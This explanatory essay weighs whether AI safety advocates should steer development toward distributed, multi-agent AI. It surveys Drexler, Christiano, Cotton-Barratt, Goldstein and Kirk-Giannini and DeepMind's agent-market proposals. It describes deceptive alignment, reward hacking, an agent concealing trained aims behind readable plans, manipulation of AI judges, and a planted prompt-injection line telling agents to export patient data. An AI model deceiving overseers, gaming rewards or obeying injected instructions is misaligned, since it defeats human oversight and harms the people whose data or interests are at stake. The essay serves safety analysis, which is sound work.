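# Should AI safety advocates steer development toward distributed AI systems?

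## What it would mean to favour distributed AI

A distributed AI system is one whose abilities come from several separate agents or components that pass work to one another. In an integrated system, which many writers call monolithic, most of the abilities come from one trained model. Most existing methods in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, assume a single powerful system. Some researchers now argue that powerful AI would be safer if its abilities came from many limited agents working together, which would imply that people who care about safety should push development that way. Other researchers think the push would fail, or that it would make the danger harder to see.

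### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. On its own, it can only take in text and produce more, so it cannot open a file, search the web or look up what it wrote yesterday. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software, called scaffolding, that feeds it prompts, routes its outputs and gives it tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools.

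Suppose a user asks for a company's revenue last quarter. The scaffolding sends the model the question and a description of the available tools. The model writes a search request as text in an agreed format. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the next prompt, and the model then produces either another request or an answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent, because it allows a system to work in several steps and change strategy when something fails. By that standard, chess engines and self-driving cars are agents too. Agents built on language models are mainly more general.

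Software that can call one model in a loop can also call several. An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task and assigns the pieces to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and corporate filings. Agent C specialises in parsing documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D can run code, and uses it to compute trends from those figures. Agent A then assembles the results into a summary. The four together can produce a financial analysis, and by stipulation none of them could do so alone. (This is an illustration and not an experiment, so it shows what the authors mean without showing how well such a team performs.)

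The example also shows modular design, in which each part has a bounded task and a defined interface, so people can test or replace it separately. Someone could test Agent C on a hundred filings with known figures, and replace it with a better parser without changing the other parts.

It doesn't specify, though, who decides the order of work. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguish "workflows", where developers fix the pattern of calls in advance, from "agents", where models direct their own process and choose their own tools. Agent A could be a fixed script or a language model that improvises. The system would count as distributed either way, but an auditor would know much more beforehand about what the script would do.

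### Composing parts and training end to end

The deeper contrast is between two ways of getting a capability in the first place. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of how developers build agents, express it in terms of a policy, meaning the rule that takes an agent from a situation to an action. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy of the language model itself, where $\theta$ stands for its trained parameters. In what they call a pipeline-based agent, the action is

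$$a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$$

where $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ is logic that people wrote by hand: when to call the model, what to show it, what to do with its output. In a model-native agent there is no such outer function, and

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta.$$

The agent's policy is the model's policy. Some software still has to carry out the searches and clicks, but planning and tool choice now happen inside the model.

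Developers do this through end-to-end training, which optimises a whole system for final results without specifying the intermediate steps. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each outcome, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Sang and colleagues give research assistants as an example: early versions of Google's Deep Research used an engineered pipeline to manage the rounds of searching and the final report, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned a model for its own product of the same name, so that the model learned the search strategy.

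In the financial report example, composition means an engineer decides that filings go to the parser before anyone computes a trend. End-to-end training instead rewards one model for good reports, and the model learns whatever procedure gets the most reward. That procedure may or may not include a table of extracted figures for a person to check.

Sang and colleagues describe pipelines as modular and somewhat interpretable, but rigid and brittle when something unforeseen happens. They are broadly enthusiastic about the model-native approach, so their concession on interpretability probably deserves some weight. It bears on legibility, which in this debate means how well people can read what a system is doing and why from the messages and plans it produces.

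A system with several agents is not necessarily composed by hand, however. Developers can put together a team of agents and then train the whole team for results, and nothing in that procedure keeps the messages between the agents readable. Sang and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which developers of agents that operate graphical interfaces trained perception, planning and execution as separate components and later began to fuse them, partly because errors in one component spread to the next. Much of the safety argument depends on how developers trained a system, which is a separate question from how many agents it has. One commenter on the online essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* raised this point against a defence of language-model agents. He suggested that the defence supported only one specific technology, which breaks tasks into steps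 that people can follow and avoids reinforcement learning on complicated end-to-end tasks.

### Three arrangements that share a name

Writers use "distributed" for at least three arrangements, and the financial report can run on any of them.

A bank might run all four agents itself. They are then specialised parts under one operator, which chose each agent, can read every message, and can switch off any agent that misbehaves. Tomašev and colleagues worry less about general-purpose AI that someone deliberately builds this way, since its developers would at least have the chance to include safeguards.

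The four agents might instead be copies of one model, each with its own instructions and tools. Tomašev and colleagues mention this as an advantage that AI collectives have over human ones, because copies are less likely to be at odds with each other. But copies are also prone to correlated failure, in which several components fail together because they share a cause, in this case the underlying model. It is also doubtful that such copies are "limited agents" in the sense the safety argument needs, because each has the model's full abilities and only its permissions and instructions hold it to a narrow job.

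In the last arrangement, the agents have different owners. The bank owns the orchestrator but buys searches from one firm, document parsing from another and number-crunching from a third. Shared protocols make this possible. Tomašev and colleagues name the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol. No single party necessarily sees the whole exchange or has the authority to stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses this setting, in which agents are deployed across organisational boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues also place their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis here. It holds that general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

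Evidence about one arrangement does not automatically apply to the others. Auditors who find a bank's in-house pipeline easy to inspect have learned little about an open network in which each firm keeps its own logs. None of the three arrangements determines who controls AI, either. One company may own every agent in a network, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that powerful interests could capture the central infrastructure meant to keep an agent market safe.

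### Safer than what?

The idea of favouring a technology for safety's sake, instead of trying to stop its rival, goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably can't be prevented, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In his nanotechnology example, defensive systems should be in place before offensive capabilities reach many independent powers.

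In the same passage Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He granted that it was dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face those dangers eventually and that having superintelligence early would help with the other threats. Many people in AI safety would now list it among the technologies to hold back. The principle is to favour the safer technology, but it doesn't include a way to work out which one that is.

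Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues set out the idea for a wider policy audience in *Differential technology development* (2022). A peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), then presented a closely matching principle under that name. They describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk: defensive technologies, safety technologies, and substitutes that do the same job with less danger. Their model case is low-emission technology. If its advocates are right, distributed AI is a substitute, because it would do work that people might otherwise have given to an integrated system, rather than defend anyone against that system or make it safer.

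A substitute has to do the job, however. Low-emission power helps the climate to the extent that it delivers electricity people would otherwise have got from coal. So the comparison that matters for AI is risk at equal capability. Write $R_D(c)$ for the risk from a distributed system that can perform tasks up to some level $c$, and $R_I(c)$ for the risk from an integrated system that can perform the same tasks. Someone who favours distributed AI on safety grounds needs

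$$R_D(c) < R_I(c)$$

at levels of $c$ high enough to be dangerous. Showing that a team of weak agents is safer than a frontier model establishes very little, because weak systems tend to be safer however their developers arrange them. The level $c$ also has to describe the whole system. Agents B, C and D each look harmless on their own, and the financial analysis appears only when they work together, so anyone who rated the team by its members would set $c$ too low.

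Even if the inequality holds, it leaves out two things that could reverse the practical advice. The first is timing. Better scaffolding makes existing models more capable, so promoting distributed systems might bring dangerous levels of $c$ sooner and leave less time to prepare. The second is the competitiveness cost, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing the safer design over the best available alternative. If this is high, developers may build the integrated system anyway.

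Sandbrink and colleagues say that putting their principle into practice requires someone who can anticipate or identify the impacts of the technologies, and someone who can influence their relative timing. They find that both requirements can sometimes be met. For distributed AI, the first requirement means knowing whether the inequality is true. The second means that safety advocates can steer, or act deliberately to make one kind of AI architecture more likely than another.

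### Predicting, governing and favouring

Three claims about distributed AI often appear together, so readers can easily see more advocacy in this literature than it contains. The first is that distributed AI will, or at least may well, arrive. The second is that if it does, it will need its own rules and oversight, beyond the testing of individual agents. The third, which is the one in dispute here, is that people should make distributed AI more likely than it would otherwise be.

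Tomašev and colleagues make the forecast in a hedged form. They argue that general intelligence may first emerge from a network, partly because cheap specialised agents will often be better value than one expensive general model, and they cite the researcher Eric Drexler's services model as a precedent. They also make the conditional claim, and most of their paper is about the safeguards such a network would need. They think work on multi-agent alignment is crucial whether general AI arrives as a patchwork or as a single system, so their case for governance does not depend on preferring the patchwork. On the third claim, they say only that a multi-agent system "may potentially prove to be a more governable substrate" than a single general AI. That is a reason to favour distributed AI, but they do not ask developers to build it in place of integrated systems.

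A person can also accept some of these claims without the others. For example, they might expect distributed AI, dread it, and want strict governance for that reason. Steering makes sense only if the outcome is still open and advocates can affect it, so a very confident forecast weakens the case for steering. If economic forces will produce distributed AI anyway, promoting it adds nothing, and if integrated systems are certain to win, promoting distributed ones is wasted effort.

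The debate has four main positions. The legibility argument is that capability assembled from parts, with readable messages and separately testable jobs, is safer than the same capability inside one opaque model. The market argument is that agents should trade under rules that make unsafe conduct expensive, and that many separate agents are easier to regulate this way than a single powerful system. A third group expects integrated systems to displace modular ones. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information*, for example, guessed that the fastest path to capable agents was more end-to-end training on complicated environments. A fourth group objects that distribution hides risk, because agents that each pass every test alone can still cause harm when they interact.

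## The case for building capability from legible parts

### A general system made of services

Writers on advanced AI have usually pictured a single system with its own goals, which might improve itself until nobody could control it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Its basic unit is the service, a system that does one kind of task with limited resources and time. Drexler's main example is language translation. A very good translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human psychology, but each job starts with one text and ends with another.

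Drexler argued that a collection of AI services can do what a general agent could do, although no single service can. If AI gradually automates all human work, it will automate the work of AI developers too. Interpreting a client's request, suggesting a design, testing it and monitoring the result can each become a service. When someone needs a job done and no service exists for it, these development services can build one. They also help to build their own successors, so the technology keeps improving without any system having to rewrite itself. Drexler concluded that people would have little incentive to build a risky self-modifying agent, because services could supply the same value with less difficulty.

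Drexler's safety argument starts from the idea that an open-ended goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any such goal. A system given a translation job that ends in a few seconds has no such reasons, however much it knows. Drexler also thinks strong optimisation usually narrows a system, because training a translator for quality and efficiency penalises any computation it spends on something else. And when developers finish a service before releasing it, customers use the same version that testers examined, which nobody can guarantee for an agent that keeps modifying itself.

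The individual services can still be opaque neural networks, because people decide what information reaches each one, how much computing power it has and which other services it can call. Drexler expects that people can also keep services from colluding by having some compete to propose solutions and others compete to find flaws in them. The critics would keep no memory of earlier rounds.

The time limits do less to prevent dangerous subgoals than they first appear to. In an online discussion of the report, Rohin Shah, a researcher who had summarized it, suggested splitting any long-term task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and hands over a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Each part is bounded, and together they can handle almost anything. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why, if someone requested a plan to cure cancer, a one-hour limit would stop the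 plan maker from proposing something that involved human extinction, and deceiving anyone who might object. Shah conceded the point, saying the dangerous subgoals had moved "one level up", out of the service and into the plan.

He still thought they would be easier to deal with there, though he had trouble saying exactly why. He argued partly that people can look at a plan before anyone carries it out, or check it against a model of what humans approve of. Dai had already pointed out that someone in a hurry could drop the readable format and have the planner write directly for machines. So a services system needs both bounded parts and people who can read what passes between them.

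### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 he reviewed it section by section and thought the abstract model still fitted well, although the technology was very different from what he had imagined. He had expected specialised systems, each built for its own job. Instead, developers could adapt one general model to many jobs by changing its instructions or training it further. He took this to show that general abilities can support focused roles.

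He had claimed that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but he now thought language models had undercut this claim significantly, though not decisively. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and he considered their development likely. He didn't find the models' lack of fixed goals very reassuring, because the same model could pursue a modest task or propose plans for world conquest, depending on its prompt.

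He still thought, however, that building a powerful unitary agent was strictly riskier and more difficult than building an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents. By then he had a more specific arrangement in mind, the open agency model, which separates proposing plans, choosing among them, carrying them out and assessing the results. Different people and AI systems can handle each stage, so the system that proposes a plan need not be the one that approves it.

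### Readable steps and weaker models

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped start a project to test models for dangerous abilities, made a more direct safety argument in a 2023 essay. He was mainly defending the publication of information about what language models can do, partly because he thought agents built from them are "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He meant programs like AutoGPT, which gave a language model a goal and called it repeatedly to choose and carry out the next step. He wrote that fears of AI taking over come mostly from scaling up optimisation inside a black box, and that these agents relied on it less.

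His first point is about how such an agent chooses each step. The model has learned from human writing, so when the scaffolding prompts it for the next step, it produces something like what a person would do or would rate highly. The agent therefore tends to drop sub-plans that people would find unacceptable, even ones that would have reached the goal. When developers instead train a system for results, they have to choose a result they can measure, and the system may score well on that measure without doing what anyone wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Christiano thought language-model agents might reach human-level usefulness before reward hacking became serious.

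That forecast was based on the models of 2023, and its reasoning holds only as long as developers don't train the agents heavily on outcomes. A person might also approve each of fifty steps and still be horrified by where they lead.

His second point speaks most directly to the comparison of risk at equal capability. Write $C(m,s)$ for the capability of a system made from a model of strength $m$ with scaffolding of quality $s$, and suppose that improving either one raises $C$. To reach some fixed level $c$, developers need

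$$C(m,s) = c,$$

so the better the scaffolding is, the weaker the model can be. The level might be the one at which AI becomes useful for alignment research, or alarming enough to make governments act.

Christiano argued that weaker models are safer partly because they are less likely to be deceptively aligned, meaning that they pursue some goal of their own and behave well in training only to avoid being corrected. He thought this risk grows with the complexity of the model that developers optimise end to end. If people design the interfaces between the pieces, each trained piece can be simpler, and deception is less likely to arise inside it.

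This is probably his strongest argument, but it depends on holding $c$ fixed. A company that puts better scaffolding around its most powerful model raises $c$ without changing $m$, and the argument gives no assurance about that case.

Christiano added that breaking a task into parts people understand makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and gives them more places to intervene. He also hoped that decomposition could extend trust from weaker models to stronger ones. People can check a modest model's individual steps, and many steps combined may give a better answer than the model could give at once. Developers can then train its successor on those better answers. He had been proposing versions of this since 2015, and language models made it seem more plausible to him.

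He did not consider the essay a complete or convincing argument, and he acknowledged that language-model agents might bring new risks as large as the old ones. He also did not recommend speeding up their development for the sake of safety.

### Where an agent's goals come from

A model trained only to continue text has no obvious goals, but a system built from it might form plans and pursue them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, also writing in 2023, identified three possible sources of this agency and thought that people should treat them very differently.

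A model may imitate an agent, because its training text contains many people with aims and it may predict what one of them would do. Cotton-Barratt considered this mostly a side issue, since a model is unlikely to imitate an especially competent agent unless someone tries hard to make it do so.

Another is selection. When developers train a model to succeed at some task, training favours planning and persistence because they help with most tasks. Selection frightened him because nobody writes down the resulting goals, and by default nobody knows quite what they are.

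The remaining source is scaffolding. A programmer writes a goal into a prompt, the model proposes a plan, and the software passes each part of the plan to another call of the model. The goal and subgoals are sentences in a file. Overseers can read the system's deliberations and change its aims by editing text. They still can't see the process inside the model that produces each sentence, but he thought that process might be much less like an agent.

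Developers can lose this benefit if they build a readable scaffold and then train the whole system for success. The training may give the model aims of its own and a reason to misrepresent them in the messages that people read. The scaffold would look the same as before, but the overseer could no longer trust it.

Cotton-Barratt therefore proposed a norm that developers should avoid intensive selection for high-level effectiveness and should get agency from scaffolding as far as possible. They could still fine-tune a model (train it further) to give honest and helpful answers to particular questions, but not to get large, open-ended things done in the world.

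He applied the same caution to the scaffolding itself. He thought it was fine to try several designs on a wide range of tasks, because such a search is unlikely to favour any particular goal. But he saw danger in searching hard for the design that does best on one fixed task, because the winning design might pursue that task in ways that never appear in its messages.

The norm restricts how developers train a system but not how many agents it contains. A single model in a hand-written loop would comply, while a team of twenty agents trained together for profit would not. This argument therefore doesn't support campaigning for "more agents".

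Cotton-Barratt thought such a norm might be politically achievable because scaffolding was a fairly good substitute for selection. He was judging the situation in 2023, when developers had invested little in scaffolding and he compared language models to a large workforce of slightly drunk experts. He took seriously the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computation tend to overtake hand-built structure, but didn't think it made transparency hopeless.

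### One task in both designs

Suppose a company asks an AI system to cut customer complaints by a fifth within three months.

In a composed design, one model call reads that goal from a file, along with the complaint records, and writes a numbered plan. Another call checks the plan against company policy. An executor then receives one approved line at a time and has permission to edit only the help pages. The first line of the plan is to rewrite the confusing refund instructions. The second is to move the complaint form to a page that few customers visit.

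An overseer can read the second line before anything happens. She deletes it and adds a sentence to the goal saying that complaining must stay as easy as it is now. The executor works only from the approved text, so deleting the line removes the action. If the planner later misreads the records, she can rerun it on the same input, find the mistake and replace the planner.

In an integrated design, the developer trains one model on thousands of simulated companies and rewards it whenever complaints fall. The overseer can read her own request, the log of edits and any reasoning the model writes as it works. But no file contains the aim that training gave the model, and her request is only one influence on what it does. If the model has learned to reduce complaints by any available route, she may find out when the edit to the form appears in the log. She can reverse the edit and add an instruction,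 which may be enough. But the tendency is still there, and it could reappear as a confusing menu or a slower form. To remove it, developers would have to change the reward, retrain the model and test what had changed.

The composed design looks good here partly because the planner wrote "move the complaint form" in plain words. It could have written "simplify the support page", and a busy overseer might have approved that. A real system would also produce far more text than she could read, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged, so other AI systems would have to do much of the checking. The company could limit what the system is allowed to edit in either design, but the composed design adds a point between the decision and the action where a person can change what happens by changing the text.

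### Goals written down as sentences

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turned these ideas into an estimate of risk in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, first published online in 2023. The paper discusses agents that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each inhabitant starts with a written backstory. The program adds each inhabitant's experiences to a written memory and feeds the important ones to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. People can then predict an inhabitant's behavior from what it apparently wants and believes, much as they predict each other's. The argument doesn't require that the inhabitant really wants or believes anything.

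Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that this design helps with three problems. One is reward misspecification, also called reward hacking, in which the reward fails to capture what the designers meant. One team wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent receives the instruction as a sentence, so nobody has to translate "stack the bricks" into a numerical reward.

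In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained agents to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved the agents to a setting with many keys and few chests, the agents collected keys as an end in itself. A language agent can list "open the chests" as a goal and "find a key" as a step in a plan, which keeps ends and means separate. Another agent, trained to seek a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line. A goal written as a sentence can specify whether the colour or the shape matters.

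The remaining problem they address is uninterpretability, the difficulty of saying why a neural network did what it did. Their answer, which is close to Cotton-Barratt's, is that the reasons are in the stored sentences.

However, the language model inside the agent is itself trained, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give examples of how that training can go wrong. Models trained on human approval tend to give people the answers they seem to want. A model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions also explained how to steal without getting caught. A well-written goal file doesn't remove these tendencies from the model that reads it. In earlier work on a similar scheme, Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed demanding defences. A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised this work and saw no comparable discussion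 for language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do suggest acting only when, say, ten instances of the model recommend the same plan, but this safeguard would catch random errors better than errors the instances share.

Their estimate begins with figures that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Given that someone builds artificial general intelligence, Carlsmith put the probability that safe versions will be much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones at 0.4. Given that, he put the probability that some systems will meet situations that set off power-seeking at 0.65. The probability that the power-seeking goes on to disempower humanity permanently is 0.4, and the probability that this would be an existential catastrophe is 0.95. Multiplying these gives

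$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10.$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower the first and third figures very substantially and the second moderately, and that the total should fall roughly tenfold. For illustration, changing the first three to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 gives

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.95 \approx 0.01.$$

These replacements are invented to show how large a cut is required. Several moderate reductions multiply into a large one, but the result is less robust than it looks because all three depend on the same two assumptions. The most capable systems must be agents of this kind, and their stored sentences must govern what they do. If developers train the agents for results until the sentences no longer govern their behavior, all three reductions disappear.

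The estimate also covers only loss of control, not misuse. An agent that faithfully follows a written goal will do so even if the goal is terrible. Yum, a critic, argued that aligning AI systems could make the world less safe overall, because malicious people could use them to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns but replied that the original claim was about humans losing control of an AI system.

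### Who is actually calling for steering

Of these writers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue most clearly for making one architecture, the language agent, more common because they consider it safer. They say the machine-learning community's near-term choices will determine how widely developers use language agents, and they call for prioritizing research into what these agents can do and supporting work to build them.

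Cotton-Barratt also wants to steer development, mainly by discouraging the dangerous alternative. In his report, Drexler mentions opportunities for "safety-oriented differential technology development" and describes following the services model as desirable, but in his 2023 update he presents the project mostly as a way to widen what safety researchers think about. He did not dispute the importance of unitary agents, but he wanted researchers to study systems of services too.

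A more recent essay, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, takes up the services model and calls for more incentives to develop specialised AI tools for science, so that they spread and work together before a single general agent can dominate. It also advertises Foresight Institute grants for work in this area. Its main concern, though, is that one organisation or AI system could gain control of everything, which legible parts alone would not prevent.

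Richard Ngo made the plainest call for steering, though he later withdrew it. In a sceptical commentary on Drexler's report, he argued that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. But he originally ended the commentary by saying it was worth looking for ways "to make modular and bounded AIs more competitive" and the services outcome more likely.

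Wei Dai quoted the sentence and disagreed with it. He argued that services that reduce risk often need broad and careful reasoning, while services that increase it can be narrow technical problem-solvers, so the harmful ones would probably arrive first. He thought a world of services might be quite unsafe and hard to make safe, while a general agent, though highly unsafe by default, might become safe with enough research. He opposed pushing for services until people better understood the order in which they would arrive.

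Ngo replied that he had analysed his last couple of sentences too shallowly and would retract them. He revised his conclusion to call for research into the ways modular, bounded systems "might be safer (or more dangerous) than alternatives".

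## The case for agent markets designed for safety

Someone who relies on legible parts has to read what the parts produce, or trust another system to read it. Advocates of agent markets rely less on this reading. They want rules that make unsafe conduct expensive for an agent's owner, so that owners have a reason to prevent it even when nobody is looking. These market-based safety mechanisms might be bonds, fees or insurance premiums.

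The fullest version of the idea comes from two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind. In September 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues described the economies that AI agents might form by trading with one another in *Virtual Agent Economies*. In December, four of them and Sébastien Krier proposed safeguards for such economies in *Distributional AGI Safety*, which they have since revised. The September paper carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own.

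### Markets by default and markets by design

In the September paper, Tomašev and colleagues define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They chose the word "sandbox" because they want agents to trade behind a controlled boundary, but an economy can meet the definition with hardly any boundary. The more permeable an economy is, the weaker its boundary and the more that events inside and outside it can affect each other. An economy where agents trade tokens for solving practice puzzles has almost no permeability and almost no value, while one where they spend dollars, email suppliers and book hotel rooms is highly permeable and very valuable.

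These economies also differ in whether people design them or they emerge as many firms separately adopt agents. The authors think that, unless someone changes course, the result will be vast, accidental and highly permeable. In practice, this means agents will take part in the ordinary economy.

The "flash crash" of 2010 is one reason this worries them. Many people attribute that sudden market collapse to automated trading programs reacting to each other faster than humans could intervene, and those programs were much simpler than current agents. A similar crash inside a permeable agent economy could spread to the human economy. A partial remedy is to give agents their own currency and restrict its exchange for ordinary money, so that a collapse among agents doesn't immediately empty anyone's bank account.

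No single actor can choose the level of permeability, though. Suppose ten firms agree that their agents will trade only inside a gated market. One firm then lets its agents deal directly with outside suppliers and gets its orders filled faster. The others have a reason to follow, even if all ten would prefer that everyone stayed inside. The authors call this a collective action problem and consider it the main reason the accidental outcome is the default.

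Much of the September paper is about fairness. More capable assistants seem to negotiate better deals for their users, so the paper proposes giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The auction counts as fair if no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency, though the paper acknowledges that a more capable agent would still bid more cleverly. A market could pass this test and still be dangerous, so the proposal adds little to the argument about safety.

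### Why general intelligence might arrive as a patchwork

The December paper begins from the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which a network becomes generally intelligent before any single agent does. In support, Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model is too expensive for most of the tasks it can do, so businesses often buy a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if the top model became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less. Demand therefore supports many specialised agents, and much of the progress comes from better ways to route work among them. On this view, AGI is a state that an economy reaches more than a product that someone builds.

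Scaffolding, the prompts and control software that developers write around a model, strengthens the tendency to specialise. Scaffolding for legal work, for example, may make the same model worse at other jobs, so different agents end up with complementary skills. Shared communication protocols then let agents find and hire each other. Humans may supply what the agents lack, such as a legal signature or physical work, perhaps without knowing what the whole system is doing.

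The authors think the change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator into a network that already contains the necessary skills. Either way, people might not notice, because nobody is responsible for testing a market. The pace also depends on how hard it is for companies to replace human work with agents. The network stays sparse if integration stays expensive, but it could become dense before the safeguards are ready if common standards make integration nearly free.

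The price argument is a good reason to expect many cheap agents. It doesn't show that they will add up to general intelligence, or that they will have many different owners, since one company could run the router and all the specialists behind it. Part of the evidence for the hypothesis is also out of date. The paper describes AI skills as patchy and notes that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. (The horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes about half the time.) METR, which makes these measurements, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A model with fewer gaps in its skills has less need of other agents, although it may still be too expensive for routine work.

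### What "more governable" means

Tomašev and colleagues mainly argue for preparing for networks of agents, but they also suggest, at the end of a passage about limiting sudden growth in capability, that a multi-agent system might be a "more governable substrate." They reason that the safety of a single general AI depends on aligning an opaque process inside one system. With many agents, people can also regulate the transactions between them, which happen in the open. People can design the market to assign responsibilities and slow things down where necessary.

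To turn this into an argument for distributed AI, an advocate of steering would have to show that distribution lowers risk at equal capability. That requires benefits that depend on having several agents, because many of the proposed safeguards would work just as well on one integrated system. A developer can restrict that system's access to the internet, require human approval for its actions, buy insurance and install an off switch. One plausible benefit of having several agents is that an overseer can expel a bad one while the rest keep working. Another is that the overseer can compare bids from competing agents. A third is that work that would otherwise happen inside a model has to cross a boundary where software can record it.

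The contrast between opaque minds and open transactions is also less sharp than it sounds, because each agent in the market is an opaque model. The proposal requires every agent to be individually aligned. The transactions are open only if the market records them and someone can understand the record.

### A risky job under the proposal

Suppose a hospital group wants to move two million patient records to a new database. Its agent, the orchestrator, looks for another firm's agent to write and run the code. The hired agent could carelessly destroy the records or dishonestly copy them. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards against such risks.

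The largest group of safeguards is in the layer called market design. Before the migration agent can bid, its owner must register it in a central directory under an unforgeable cryptographic identifier and tie that identifier to the owner's verified legal identity. The same applies to any helper agents it creates, so there is always a person or company to pursue. The agent also registers a role, such as "code executor", and the market's software grants only the access that the role requires. The agent can't directly call an agent in the patient-data market, because a firewall sends such requests through a slow, monitored gateway.

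The hospital and the owner then agree on a smart contract, a program that releases payment when stated conditions hold. The conditions can include a limit on computing power and a ban on reading certain tables. Because the job is high-stakes, the owner also places a bond in escrow, a neutral account that holds the money until the work is finished. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the hospital or to an insurance pool.

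While the agent works, the market controls what passes in and out. The agent gets outside information through approved interfaces instead of the open web. Filters check this information for hidden instructions, because an attacker might plant a line in a software manual telling any agent that reads it to export the data. A person must approve any change to the live hospital system before it goes through. A tamper-evident ledger records each step.

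The next layer, baseline agent safety, covers the agent itself. The agent needs certificates showing that it can withstand hostile inputs, it must run in its own container, and authorised people must be able to interrupt it. Interrupting the agent must also interrupt any work it has delegated. If it has handed the copying to six helpers, pausing only the agent leaves six programs still writing to the database.

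In the monitoring layer, automated systems watch the whole market for warning signs, and independent human investigators have the authority to step in. Testers attack the market continually to find weaknesses. If half the records disappear, forensic tools reconstruct the chain of prompts and actions that led to the loss.

Regulation is the outermost layer. The investigators may find that no single agent caused the loss. One misread a date format, another trusted the result, and a third checked the wrong sample of rows. The proposal is to handle this as corporate law does, where the firm is liable as a single entity even when no employee is clearly to blame. Insurers would charge more for riskier roles, and could keep an agent out of the market by refusing to cover it. Countries would also need international agreements, or owners could move their agents to wherever the rules were weakest.

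The proposal is for defence in depth, in which no single measure is expected to be enough. One layer can make up for another's failure only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons, and critics of distribution dispute that they do.

### Deciding whether the job went well

Someone or something has to determine whether the smart contract's conditions hold. An ordinary program can compare the number of records in the two databases, but it can't tell whether doctors will find the new notes as easy to use as the old ones. For questions like this, the authors propose an AI judge, a model that reads the contract and the output and returns a pass or fail. Because agents might try to manipulate the judge, the authors want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly.

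*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, suggests a way to need judges less often. It recommends that an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent splits the task further until each piece matches an available test. The paper also recommends stricter controls on steps that nobody can undo. In the hospital's case, it is easy to verify that the records were copied correctly, by comparing the copies, and that the originals were deleted. The hospital can easily undo the copying but not the deletion, so the deletion deserves a separate approval.

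Splitting a job into contracts adds negotiation, checking and computing time, and the authors accept that for small, routine tasks this overhead can exceed the value of the work. Tests of the separate parts can also miss problems that appear only in the finished job. For example, every table may pass its test while the records as a whole are harder to use in an emergency.

### Fees, circuit breakers and capability caps

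Bonds penalize violations that someone can identify. Other harms come from many small acts, each permissible, that impose costs on other people. Economists call these costs externalities, and the standard remedy is a tax equal to the cost imposed.

The worked example in the December paper is a shared database that agents search. If one agent fills it with near-duplicates, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues would charge a fee for each new entry, based on its similarity to existing verified entries. An agent would pay a high fee to submit text that is 95% redundant, but little to submit something new and verifiable. This gives agents a reason to filter their own submissions, so nobody has to set a limit on the number. The researchers note that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the market would need a way to estimate the value of information for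 each kind of problem. They also mention tiny taxes on every interaction between agents to discourage floods of requests, but warn that these taxes carry their own risks.

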